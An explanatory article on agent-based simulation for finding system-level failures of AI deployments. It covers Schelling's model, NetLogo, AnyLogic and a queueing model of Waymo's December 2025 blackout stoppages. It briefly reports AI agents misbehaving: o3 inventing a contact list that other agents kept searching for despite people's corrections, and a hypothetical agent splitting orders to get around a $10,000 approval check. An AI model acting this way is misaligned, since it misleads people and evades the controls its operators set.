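# Agent-based simulation for finding system-level failures of AI deployments

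## What an agent-based model is and how NetLogo and AnyLogic run one

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many interacting agents, used to study how the whole system behaves. Epidemiologists use such models to study how diseases spread, traffic engineers to study jams, and economists to study markets. Researchers now also build them to study deployments of artificial intelligence (AI), in which many AI systems act at the same time among people, roads, markets and computer networks. A driverless car or a trading program can pass every test its maker runs on it alone and still contribute to a failure that arises only when hundreds of copies interact. Researchers can use simulation to look for such failures before deployment.

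An agent is a simulated actor with its own state and its own way of choosing actions. The state is whatever the program stores about that actor, such as a position, a bank balance, or a record of past dealings. The environment is everything else in the simulation that the agents can sense or change, such as a street grid or a list of prices. A rule turns what an agent observes into an action. A rule-based agent follows rules that a modeller has written out explicitly, while a learned agent's behaviour comes from a trained model.

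Simulated time usually advances in equal steps, and in each time step the program goes through the same cycle:

1. Observe: the program gives each agent the part of the environment that it can sense, for instance the eight squares around it.
2. Decide: the agent's rule turns that observation into an action.
3. Act: the agent moves, buys, sends a message or stays put.
4. Update: the program works out what the actions have done to the environment, such as who now occupies which square or how long a queue has grown.
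5. Record: the program saves the measurements that the modeller cares about and moves the clock forward.

Modellers have to choose whether agents act in turn, each observing the result of the previous move, or all at once from the same snapshot. This choice can decide the outcome. For example, if two simulated cars are next to the same gap in traffic and act at once, both drive into it, but if they act in turn, the second car sees that the gap is taken and stays out.

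A run is one execution of the simulation from start to finish. Most models include chance, so the program draws random numbers, all of which are determined by a number called the seed. Running the same program with the same seed reproduces a run exactly. Changing the seed produces another possible history of the same system. A modeller who finds a failure under one seed can therefore replay it to see how it began, then try a few hundred other seeds to see how often it recurs.

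### Schelling's model and emergence

Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) describes a model small enough to work by hand. It starts with 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line, in random order. Each member's neighbours are the four nearest members on each side, or fewer near the ends of the line. A member is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. A discontented member moves to the nearest point where half of its neighbours would match it and inserts itself there, without anticipating what the others will do.

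At the start, 26 members were discontented. Schelling moved them in turn from left to right, which made eight others discontented, and then moved those. Everyone was then content, and the line consisted of six solid blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 members. On average, 81.5% of a member's neighbours were now of its own kind, although the rule required only half. Thirty of the 70 members had no neighbour of the other kind. A line that alternated stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, with exactly half of each member's neighbours of its own kind.

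The blocks grow because every move changes two neighbourhoods. When a star leaves a mixed stretch, the stars it leaves behind lose a matching neighbour, and some become discontented in turn. Where it arrives, other stars become more likely to stay and zeros more likely to leave.

Modellers call a pattern like this emergent, meaning that it exists at the level of the whole system, comes out of the interaction between agents, and appears in no agent's rule. Schelling's rule consists of a count and a threshold and doesn't mention blocks, so the outcome would have been hard to predict from the rule alone. Someone who saw only the final line would probably have guessed, wrongly, that each member insisted on being surrounded by its own kind. Schelling also concluded that the pattern of a whole population is usually poor evidence of what its members wanted.

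Schelling got similar results with other random sequences, which produced between five and eight blocks, most often six. He also tried a board of 13 by 16 squares holding 138 counters. Each counter's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares, and a discontented counter moves to the nearest vacant square that suits it. At first 43 counters were discontented, and on average 53% of a zero's neighbours and 46% of a star's were of its own kind. By the end the shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths. Working from the top left corner gave a different map from working outwards from the centre, but both were clearly clustered. Results that recur like this while the details vary are useful to anyone looking for failures.

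Changing a rule can also have effects that are hard to predict. Schelling considered a line on which one kind of member is a small minority, so places where half the neighbours match are rare and far apart. He then limited how far members could travel, and let those who found no such place within reach settle for three matching neighbours out of eight. Even so, everyone ended up in a neighbourhood at least half alike, and with less travelling than before, because the limit led members to join small nearby clusters, which then grew.

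Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong separation under its assumptions, but it does not establish why any real city is segregated. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring web note, denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation came about in America. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and income differences at the outset, and ranked individual choice below both as a subject of social concern. Validation is the separate step of checking whether a real system resembles the modelled one.

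### NetLogo

NetLogo is a free, open-source program and programming language for agent-based models. Uri Wilensky of Northwestern University first released it in 1999. Teachers use it in schools, and researchers have used it in thousands of published papers. Its vocabulary comes from Logo, a language for children in which a "turtle" draws lines on a screen. In NetLogo, turtles are the agents that move, patches are the squares of the grid they move on, and a tick is one time step. Patches can have their own states and rules, so a patch can represent a field that regrows or a road that ices over.

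NetLogo comes with *Segregation*, a version of Schelling's board with a slider that sets the share of similar neighbours each agent requires. With the slider at 30%, agents begin with about 50% similar neighbours, because the model scatters them at random, and finish with about 70%.

Wilensky's code for *Segregation* fits on a page, and an older published copy shows the simulation cycle almost line by line. At each tick the program first checks whether every turtle is happy, and stops the run if so. Otherwise each unhappy turtle turns in a random direction and jumps up to ten patches, and keeps jumping until it lands on an empty one. The program then counts each turtle's neighbours on the eight surrounding patches and marks the turtle as happy if

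similar neighbours ≥ (required percentage × all neighbours) / 100.

Finally, it computes the overall percentages of similar neighbours and unhappy turtles, and advances the tick counter. With six neighbours and a setting of 30%, the threshold is 1.8, so a turtle needs at least two similar neighbours to be happy. A turtle with no neighbours also counts as happy, because its threshold is zero. The modeller may not have intended this, and such small consequences are easy to overlook in a larger program.

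The code also departs from Schelling's procedure in two ways. Schelling moved each discontented counter to the nearest place that suited it, whereas the NetLogo turtles jump without first checking whether the new place suits them. He also let a counter stay if its neighbourhood had improved by the time its turn came. The NetLogo program updates happiness only after all the unhappy turtles have moved, so a turtle in that position jumps anyway. Clusters form under both procedures, which is some evidence that neither detail causes them.

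BehaviorSpace, a tool inside NetLogo, runs a model many times while varying its settings systematically (a parameter sweep) and saves the results. Version 7.0.4 is the latest full release in NetLogo's *Version History*. Wilensky announced it on 1 May in *NetLogo 7.0.4 released* (2026). A preview of version 7.1 is available for testing.

### AnyLogic and the three kinds of simulation

AnyLogic is a commercial program, with a free edition for learners, that companies use to simulate factories, hospitals, supply chains and traffic. It differs from NetLogo mainly in that it supports three kinds of simulation equally and lets a modeller combine them in one model. *Multi-Method Modeling* (Borshchev, 2013), which comes from the company that makes AnyLogic, treats the three as different viewpoints on the same world. For example, each can represent a company's customer-service line.

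A system dynamics model represents totals, called stocks, such as the number of customers waiting. The modeller draws the stocks and the flows that fill and drain them, and the program solves equations for how the totals change, without representing any individual customer. A discrete-event simulation represents a process, in which a request might arrive, join a queue, occupy a clerk for four minutes and leave. The simulation clock jumps from each event to the next. An agent-based model represents individuals, such as customers who have their own histories, remember how their last call went and talk to one another.

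The choice of method depends largely on what the modeller knows and wants to find out. AnyLogic's *Multimethod modeling* recommends agents when there is data about individuals, system dynamics when the only information is about relationships across the whole system, and discrete events when the system is easy to describe as a process. Agents generally need the most data and computing time, so they would be wasteful for a simple question such as how many clerks are needed to handle a steady stream of calls.

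Many systems need more than one kind of model. In Borshchev's version of the service line, the customers are agents and the service is a discrete-event process. Poor service leads customers to ask again, the repeated requests add to the load, and some frustrated customers leave for good. A process model with a fixed arrival rate would leave out this feedback, because events in the queue could not change how many people joined it.

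Borshchev also models an epidemic. The agents are 2,000 patients, each linked to others living within 30 miles, and each passes through stages from susceptible to infected to recovered. A patient who notices symptoms asks for treatment at a clinic, which is modeled as a process with limited capacity. Treated patients always recover, but untreated patients may die. The spread of the disease therefore determines the clinic's queue, which in turn affects the course of the disease.

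In another of Borshchev's examples, a supply chain modelled as a process supplies a consumer market modelled with system dynamics. Whenever a product is in stock and a customer is waiting, the program removes one product and moves one customer from the waiting total to the user total. The supply chain meets demand at first. Between about day 40 and day 100, when most of the market is buying, it runs at full capacity but the number of customers waiting stays high. Later, demand settles at about 17 replacement purchases a day, which the chain meets easily. Someone who tested the chain only against early or late demand would have missed the backlog.

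The current version of AnyLogic is 8.9.9, from June 2026. Version 9 is still a technology preview, with release 0.4 dated May 2026. For road traffic, many researchers instead use SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a free simulator from the German Aerospace Center that moves each vehicle individually through a street network.

### Replacing a written rule with a trained model

Unlike a written rule, a learned agent can respond to situations that nobody listed in advance. When the system under study is a trained model, the modeller can put that model into the simulation. Only the decision step of the cycle changes. In that step, the simulator now turns the agent's situation into numbers or text, calls the model, parses the reply into an action, and applies the action to the environment. Both NetLogo and AnyLogic can do this through Python, the language most people use to run trained models.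 NetLogo has a Python extension, and AnyLogic has an add-on called Pypeline.

Suppose an agent on Schelling's board has two similar neighbours and four different ones. One kind of learned agent uses a reinforcement-learning policy, a model that has learned by trial and error which actions bring more reward. The simulator passes the policy the numbers 2 and 4, the policy returns a score for staying and a score for moving, and the simulator carries out the action with the higher score. An LLM agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The simulator sends the model a short description of the neighbourhood and an instruction to answer STAY or MOVE, then searches the reply for either word.

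A language model may reply with a paragraph about the merits of both options instead of choosing one, or choose an action that the environment does not allow, such as moving to an occupied square. The modeller has to decide whether the simulator then tries again, treats the reply as "stay" or stops the run. That decision is part of the agent-based model, and it can shift the results if one reply in twenty is unusable. The wording of the description given to the agent can also shift the results, because it determines what the agent can take into account.

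Replacing a written rule with a language model makes a run much more expensive. If 2,000 agents each decide once in each of 500 time steps, a run contains a million decisions. An ordinary laptop gets through them quickly if the rule only compares two numbers. If each decision is a call to a language model at a tenth of a cent, the run costs $1,000, and a hundred runs with different seeds cost $100,000. A small reinforcement-learning policy is far cheaper. Modellers who need a language model can use fewer agents, call the model only when an agent's situation has changed, or store replies and reuse them. On Schelling's board, eight surrounding squares allow only 45 combinations of similar and different neighbours, so 45 stored replies would cover every case and amount to a written rule in the form of a table. Stored replies would also make every agent in the same situation do the same thing,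 which is a strong assumption in a model meant to reveal herd behaviour.

Runs also become harder to repeat. The seed fixes the simulator's random draws, but it does not control a language model on another company's servers. The model usually picks its words partly at random, can give slightly different output even with that randomness turned down, and may become unavailable when the company replaces it. Running a downloaded model on one's own machines removes some of these problems. Otherwise, the modeller can save every reply and replay the run from the record. This is enough to study a failure that has already occurred, but not to find out what would have prevented it, because once a changed setting puts an agent in a new situation, there is no saved reply to use.

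The greatest loss is probably in readability. Anyone can see from the line of NetLogo code that makes a turtle unhappy that it contains no preference for large clusters. A trained model's behaviour depends instead on millions or billions of numbers, and in practice a modeller learns what it will do by trying it in many situations. An LLM agent can give reasons for its choice, but those reasons may not be what produced it. This makes emergence harder to establish. The text used to train large language models very probably includes descriptions of Schelling's result, so if LLM agents on a board sort themselves into blocks, a modeller cannot tell from the pattern alone whether it came from their interaction or from the training text.

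## What counts as a system-level failure, and why simulate to find it

A system-level failure is a harmful outcome that arises from interaction between components and would not appear in a test of any component alone. The components may be AI agents, people, ordinary software or physical equipment. The definition includes harm because emergent outcomes are common and often harmless. The six blocks on Schelling's line were emergent, but they would count as a failure only if someone had needed the line to stay mixed.

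An investigator can test whether a failure is of this kind by running each component alone on the same inputs and checking whether the harm disappears. For each run, the investigator switches off the other components, leaves the rest of the world as it was before the failure, and gives the component the same outside information as before. If the component normally relies on a message from another one, the investigator supplies a correct message so that the other component's mistake isn't attributed to the one being tested.

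Often the harm shrinks instead of disappearing, so it helps to measure it. Let H(i) be the harm when component i runs alone, and H(all) the harm when all n components run together. Then

harm due to interaction = H(all) − [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(n)].

A result close to zero means the components' separate faults account for the damage, while a large positive result means most of the damage came from interaction. The result can also be negative, since agents sometimes correct one another's errors, for example by voting.

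Deliberate misuse differs from system-level failure because it depends on someone's intent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can produce dangerous outcomes with no malicious person and no misaligned AI, when choices that look reasonable locally combine badly. Misuse and system-level failure can also occur together, as when a fraudster feeds one agent a false message that the others pass on. Stopping the fraudster would prevent that incident, but an honest mistake could still cause the same failure later.

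### Hard cases

Suppose a company runs a hundred agents, each of which handles one task per round and gets 1% of its tasks wrong. If the errors are independent, there is on average one error per round, and 63% of rounds contain at least one. That error rate may be unacceptable, but it is not a system-level failure, because testing each agent separately would have been enough to predict it.

The answer changes if the agents share a model and all fail on the same inputs. The average is still one error per round, but now all hundred agents fail together in one round out of a hundred. If the company can handle nine errors in a round but breaks down at ten, independent errors would cause a breakdown about once in 13 million rounds, and shared errors once in 100. Testing a single agent would not reveal the difference. Real models probably fall between these two cases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent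 systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A bad model update that a vendor sends to every customer is a component fault, however many customers it reaches. Any customer could have found it by testing the update alone, and the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. Interaction matters only for harm that customers cause one another, for instance if they all call the same helpline at once and nobody gets through.

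The third case is imaginary and comes from the same team at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a retailer with three LLM agents. The forecasting agent detects a craze for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand at current prices. The ordering agent buys enough stock to meet it. Meanwhile the pricing agent, whose goal is to maximise profit margins, raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying at the higher price just as the shipments arrive, and the warehouse fills with unsold consoles.

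To apply the test, suppose that the shop normally stocks and sells 100 consoles, that 400 customers would buy one at the old price, and that only 40 would pay the new price. With only the ordering agent running, the shop buys 400 consoles and sells them all. With only the pricing agent running, it stocks the usual 100 and has 60 left unsold. When both run, the shop buys 400 and has 360 left, so the interaction accounts for 300 of the unsold consoles. The failure is still partly due to the pricing agent, and testing it alone would have shown that it overestimates what people will pay, but not that the warehouse would fill up.

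Failures that start with one component's error usually combine a component fault with a system-level failure. In 2025, several AI agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, when OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as evidence that the list existed. Reid and colleagues recount in their 2026 report that four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Inventing the list was a component fault, but the long search was a system-level failure because it required the shared files and the other agents.

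Whether a failure counts as system-level also depends on how the investigator divides the system into components. A wholesaler might see the whole retailer as one component, and the retailer's full warehouse as that component's fault. The investigator therefore has to decide what the components are, and what counts as harm, before running the test.

### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known account of how systems fail through interaction. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems produce accidents as a normal result of how they are built. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* identifies complex interactions and tight coupling as the two properties responsible.

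Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily follow. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has complex interactions, while an assembly line is linear. Coupling is tight when steps cannot wait, their order cannot change, and there are few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher or delay a decision.

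In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly, and the result can spread before anyone understands it. Since no part is perfect, such a combination will occur eventually, even if rarely. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, any one of which the operators could easily have handled. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators followed their training and made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

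In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) did not count Chernobyl, Fukushima or the Bhopal chemical disaster as normal accidents, because the people in charge had not tried hard to operate safely. His normal accidents also begin with two or more failures, whereas a system-level failure can occur when every component works as specified.

Critics have questioned whether any evidence could count against Perrow's theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* observes that a clean record never refutes it, because an accident may still happen, and that redrawing the system's boundary can change whether an accident counts as normal. According to the rival High Reliability Theory, training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at all levels can keep dangerous systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the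 US nuclear defence system and found Perrow's more convincing.

The theory is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular AI deployment will fail, but it helps an investigator decide where to look. Agents that act on one another's output faster than a person can intervene are tightly coupled. Whether their interactions are also complex depends on the deployment, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly asks anyone who applies Perrow to AI to describe those interactions. Perrow's remedy was to divide systems into modules that keep failures from spreading. Engineers can then test each module independently, which would leave fewer failures for a simulation of the whole system to find.

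### Two classifications of failures

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list six failure modes for LLM agents that a single organisation controls. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, look at harm to whole societies. Working at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, they drew 17 risks from published research and from two imagined futures, an electricity grid and a welfare system full of AI agents. They sort these risks into seven categories, some of which depend on when in a system's life the trouble begins. Much of the two lists can be matched:

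| What goes wrong | Reid and colleagues | Darius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compete for something limited | Mixed motive dynamics | Mismanagement of shared resources |
| Many agents do the same thing | Monoculture collapse | Herding behaviour |
| Errors spread and gain support | Cascading reliability failures; conformity bias | Strong coupling; initial signal propagation |
| Agents lack information about one another | Inter-agent communication failures; deficient theory of mind | Inadequate communication |
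| Agents adapt to one another in harmful ways | Mixed motive dynamics | Tacit collusion; strategic misalignment |

Reid and colleagues classify the retailer case as a lack of "theory of mind", which here means a model of what other agents know and will do.

The two groups agree most clearly that safe agents do not guarantee a safe system. Darius and colleagues list this as a separate risk and cite experiments in which a group of language models behaved in ways that researchers could not predict by adding up each model's results. But the overlap between the two groups' lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on the same earlier survey of multi-agent risks and many of their examples are invented.

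Agents can make the same mistake for different reasons. Monoculture collapse happens because agents share a model, while strong coupling happens because they trust and copy one another. Hiding the agents' answers from one another prevents copying, but it doesn't remove a blind spot they all share.

Some entries also only partly fit the definition of a system-level failure. Reid and colleagues illustrate monoculture collapse with five fraud-detection agents, all built on one model, that miss the same new kind of fraud. Testing any one of them on that fraud would have exposed the problem, so the miss is a component fault present in all five copies. Separate tests would not show how little protection the extra agents provide. If each agent misses one fraud in ten, all five will miss the same fraud one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share exactly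 the same blind spot.

### The argument for simulation

The case for looking for such failures in a simulation rests on four premises:

1. Outcomes depend on the history of interaction.
2. The possible histories are too many to list.
3. Trials in the real world are costly or irreversible.
4. A simulation preserves the interactions that matter.

A second imaginary retailer in the Gradient Institute's 2025 report shows how a failure can build up over several exchanges between agents. One agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to limit the cash tied up in them. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, the cash agent starts to require approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each move responds to the previous one, so a test that gave either agent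 a single prompt would be unlikely to produce the split orders. But when the team asked companies about their systems in 2026, they found that many customer-facing ones simply pass a request from one agent to the next, with its full context and only one agent active at a time. Testing each handoff may be enough for those systems.

The number of possible histories grows very quickly. Three agents that each choose among three actions for ten rounds can produce 3³⁰ histories, or about 206 trillion. Simulation only samples these histories, so it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a thousand runs. Still, the simulated agents actually produced every history in the sample, whereas most histories on a complete list would never occur.

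Hazard analysis on paper doesn't need the list. Engineers look for hazards, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines as states of a system that come before an accident, and then redesign the system to eliminate them or add controls that bring it back to normal. For the first retailer, the hazard is a large order on its way while the price is far above what the forecast assumed. An analyst who knew the three agents' goals could probably spot this in an afternoon, and a rule that freezes the price until the stock arrives would remove it. Such an analysis is quick and should come first, but it rarely shows how large an effect will be. Darius and colleagues conclude that a diagram of who influences whom indicates the form of an effect but doesn't predict the effect itself. It can show that rising prices attract more buying, but not whether the result is a small fluctuation or a flash crash.

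The advantage of a small pilot is that its customers, roads or prices are real. The retailer could try its agents in one shop, with a budget small enough to lose. For many office deployments like this, a pilot would work at least as well as a simulation. Pilots are much less useful for finding failures that need scale or a rare trigger. A trial with a few driverless taxis on an ordinary day would probably not have revealed the stoppages across a whole fleet in the San Francisco blackout. Pilots also tend to have closer human supervision than the final system, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems. CSIRO's *System-Level RAI Simulation*, a guide to responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, recommends simulation as a cheaper way to find serious harms before deployment, but warns that a simulation's assumptions limit its accuracy.

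That warning concerns the fourth premise. If a simulation of the first retailer makes demand depend only on the craze, not the price, every console sells in every run, whatever the seed. A simulation can also produce failures that would not happen in reality, for instance if it leaves out a manager who would have cancelled the order.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for a simulation's limits by multiplying the failure rate it produces by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a rate of 2% becomes 10%. This helps when the simulation includes the right interactions but gets their strength wrong. If it omits the interaction that causes the failure, the simulated rate may be zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

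Modellers can judge the first three premises largely from a deployment's design and how serious a mistake would be. The fourth is a claim about how closely the simulation resembles the real system, so it needs validation. This is difficult because modellers run the simulation partly to find out which interactions matter. When a run produces a failure, they can trace it and check whether each step could really happen. A run without failures gives them no such steps to check, so trust in it depends almost entirely on evidence that the model includes the right interactions. For the retailer, that evidence would include sales records showing how far demand falls when prices rise, and purchasing records showing how often staff cancel an order in time.

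## Overload: modelling the robotaxi stoppages in the San Francisco blackout

Overload occurs when requests reach a shared resource faster than it can handle them. It can cause a system to fail even when its components work well separately, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, employs a shared team of remote assistants who answer requests from its cars, usually within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and too many cars sent requests at once. Some stood in the road until an assistant replied.

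### The afternoon of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The utility, PG&E, said the main outage began at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how its cars behaved during the blackout. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, although Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 PM because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed down. At about 5:55 PM,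 Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Waymo did not explain why requests surged two hours after the outage had peaked.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the area during those eleven hours. The regulator defines a stop as lasting at least 120 seconds and ending only with outside help. Waymo pointed out that dark signals did not cause all of the stops, since the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

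More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest manually, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was a second queue, and it was overloaded along with the first. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

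Tests of a single car would have given little warning of the stoppages, because a request from one car at one dark signal would have received an answer almost at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

### A queue with cars as agents

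A small model can show how such a stoppage develops. The cars are agents, each of which is either driving or stopped with an unanswered request. The assistants form a process with limited capacity, like the clinic in Borshchev's epidemic. Three quantities describe the queue:

- The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests per minute.
- The service rate, μ, is the number of requests that one assistant can complete per minute.
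- Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the assistants' time that the requests take up. With c assistants, ρ = λ / (c × μ).

The following numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. The dark area has 400 cars, and each meets a dark signal once every 3 minutes of driving, on average. Each of the 20 assistants takes 30 seconds per request, so μ is 2 requests a minute, and together they can complete 40 a minute. A fraction p of encounters with dark signals triggers a request. Otherwise, the car crosses without delay.

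Waymo has not published values for most of these. Senator Edward Markey asked the industry about remote staff in February 2026, and several companies replied by letter, including Waymo and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026). Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, compared with one for 20 in the model, although Waymo's assistants also answer many other kinds of questions, and most of the fleet is not in a blackout. Waymo's figures date from two months after the outage.

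A stopped car meets no new signals, so only moving cars send requests. If S cars are stopped,

λ = (400 − S) × p / 3.

A standard result called Little's law connects the number of stopped cars to the average length of a stop, W, in minutes:

S = λ × W.

In the first case, 20% of encounters trigger a request. The assistants can keep up, at 65% utilisation, so a stop lasts little more than the half-minute it takes to answer. The two equations then give 25.8 requests a minute and about 13 stopped cars.

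When 40% of encounters trigger a request, the 20 assistants on duty cannot keep up, because answering every request immediately would take 25. They complete 40 requests a minute, and the backlog grows until the cars still moving send only 40 a minute. That happens when 300 cars are moving, since 300 × 0.4 / 3 = 40. The other 100 are stopped, and by Little's law each stop lasts 100 / 40 = 2.5 minutes on average, or 150 seconds. Doubling the share of encounters that trigger a request therefore multiplies the number of stopped cars by nearly eight.

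The assistants reach capacity when all 20 are busy and the other 380 cars send 40 requests a minute. Solving 380 × p / 3 = 40 gives p ≈ 32%. Well below that point, raising the share from 10% to 20% adds only about six stopped cars, so someone who extrapolated from small outages would expect a large one to cause little disruption.

These figures are averages, and a simulation with random timing gives worse results near the threshold. Requests come in bunches, and an assistant who is idle for a minute can't use that time on the next bunch. If driving and answering times are exponentially distributed, as queueing formulas usually assume, an average of about 32 cars are stopped at the threshold, compared with 20 by simple arithmetic. The jam also forms quickly, with nearly 80 cars stopped ten minutes after the share jumps from 20% to 40%.

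With the full backlog, about three-quarters of the stops in the 40% case last longer than two minutes. The model would therefore take about 52 minutes to produce the 1,593 long stops that Waymo logged, close to the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. This match is a coincidence, since Waymo's total covers eleven hours and includes stops with other causes, and many other combinations of staff, cars and request rates would fit it equally well.

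### When stopped cars cause more requests

In the model so far, a stopped car affects others only by taking up an assistant's time, but on a street it can also block them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. If three robotaxis are lined up at a junction, answering the last one first frees none of them. A plain queue can't represent this because it has no streets, but an agent-based model that gives every car a position can. That model would also need rules or trained models to simulate the human drivers around the robotaxis.

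Obstacles can create work for the assistants as well. According to Waymo's letter, one of their tasks is to suggest paths around them. Suppose that each stopped car adds 0.2 percentage points to the share of encounters that trigger a request, because cars nearby find the junction partly blocked. The share then starts at 20% and rises with the number of stopped cars:

p = 0.20 + 0.002 × S.

The same city can now settle into either of two states. In one, about 15 cars are stopped and the assistants cope easily. In the other, the share has risen to 60% and 200 cars are stopped for five minutes each. The 200 cars still moving send 40 requests a minute, exactly as many as the assistants can answer, so the jam stays the same size. The backlog clears if fewer than 100 cars are stopped, but above that number the stopped cars help to stop others. A disturbance that briefly stops 120 cars could therefore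 leave the streets jammed long after it has ended.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each stopped car adds 0.2 points. If each adds only 0.1, the jammed condition disappears. Hiring a twenty-first assistant also removes it in principle, but with 150 cars stopped, the backlog would then shrink by only one car every three minutes. To find out whether a real fleet could get stuck like this, its operator could check its logs for how often a car requests help because another robotaxi is in its way.

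### Comparing remedies

The table compares remedies using the basic model, without the effect of obstacles. It starts from the case in which 40% of encounters trigger a request and changes one thing at a time. The figures allow for random timing.

| Change | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 seconds |
| 30 assistants instead of 20 | 26 | 31 seconds |
| A notice of the outage that halves requests per encounter | 13 | 30 seconds |
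| Cars act alone if no assistant takes up their request within 60 seconds | roughly 60 | roughly 80 seconds, including the half-minute that an assistant needs |
| 250 cars on the road instead of 400 | 16 | 31 seconds |

Extra staff work well if the operator knows how many it will need. If every dark signal triggered a request, 400 cars would keep 57 assistants busy, but most of those assistants would be idle on an ordinary day. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

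Waymo's chosen remedy is to tell the fleet about the outage. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests for confirmation at dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. In the model, a notice that arrives when 100 cars are already stopped reduces that number to 20 in about five minutes, so most of the benefit depends on how soon someone sends it. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and cars that send fewer of them cross more dark junctions without a human check. The model leaves out this main possible drawback, so comparing the remedies on safety would also require modelling collisions.

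A notice about dark signals also doesn't help when something else, such as a flood, causes the surge. A time limit on waiting is less effective in the table and leaves more than a tenth of requests unanswered, but it works whatever the reason for the requests. If every encounter triggers a request, a 60-second limit leaves roughly 110 cars stopped instead of 280.

It then matters what a car does when its time runs out. If nobody responds to a request, Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar fallback for cars that lose their connection. But in the blackout many cars were apparently connected and got their answers late, and Waymo's filing describes cars that wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. Walker Smith has argued for four years that the industry's technical standard should set a minimum for the condition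 in which a car may stop when it cannot continue. In his view, a car should arguably carry a lower automation rating if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if needed, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. On 20 December Waymo was already returning cars to the depot before the surge because of power cuts at its facilities, but it suspended the service and sped up the withdrawal only after the backlog had formed. In the model, 20 assistants can support at most 320 cars at a 40% share, so an operator who knew the share could work out in advance when to begin withdrawing cars. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo paused rides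 ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving.

Outsiders cannot check such plans without data. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

### The objection from hindsight

A blackout is easy to model once one has happened. Critics could fairly object that nobody would have thought to include one beforehand, and that a modeller who tried to cover every imaginable disaster would never finish. Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" for its fleet.

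Evidence from before the outage counts against this objection. In August 2023, several robotaxis from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, stalled in San Francisco when a music festival overloaded the mobile network. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023) asked whether disabled robotaxis would clog the streets after an earthquake. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended scenario planning and emergency plans for automated transport.

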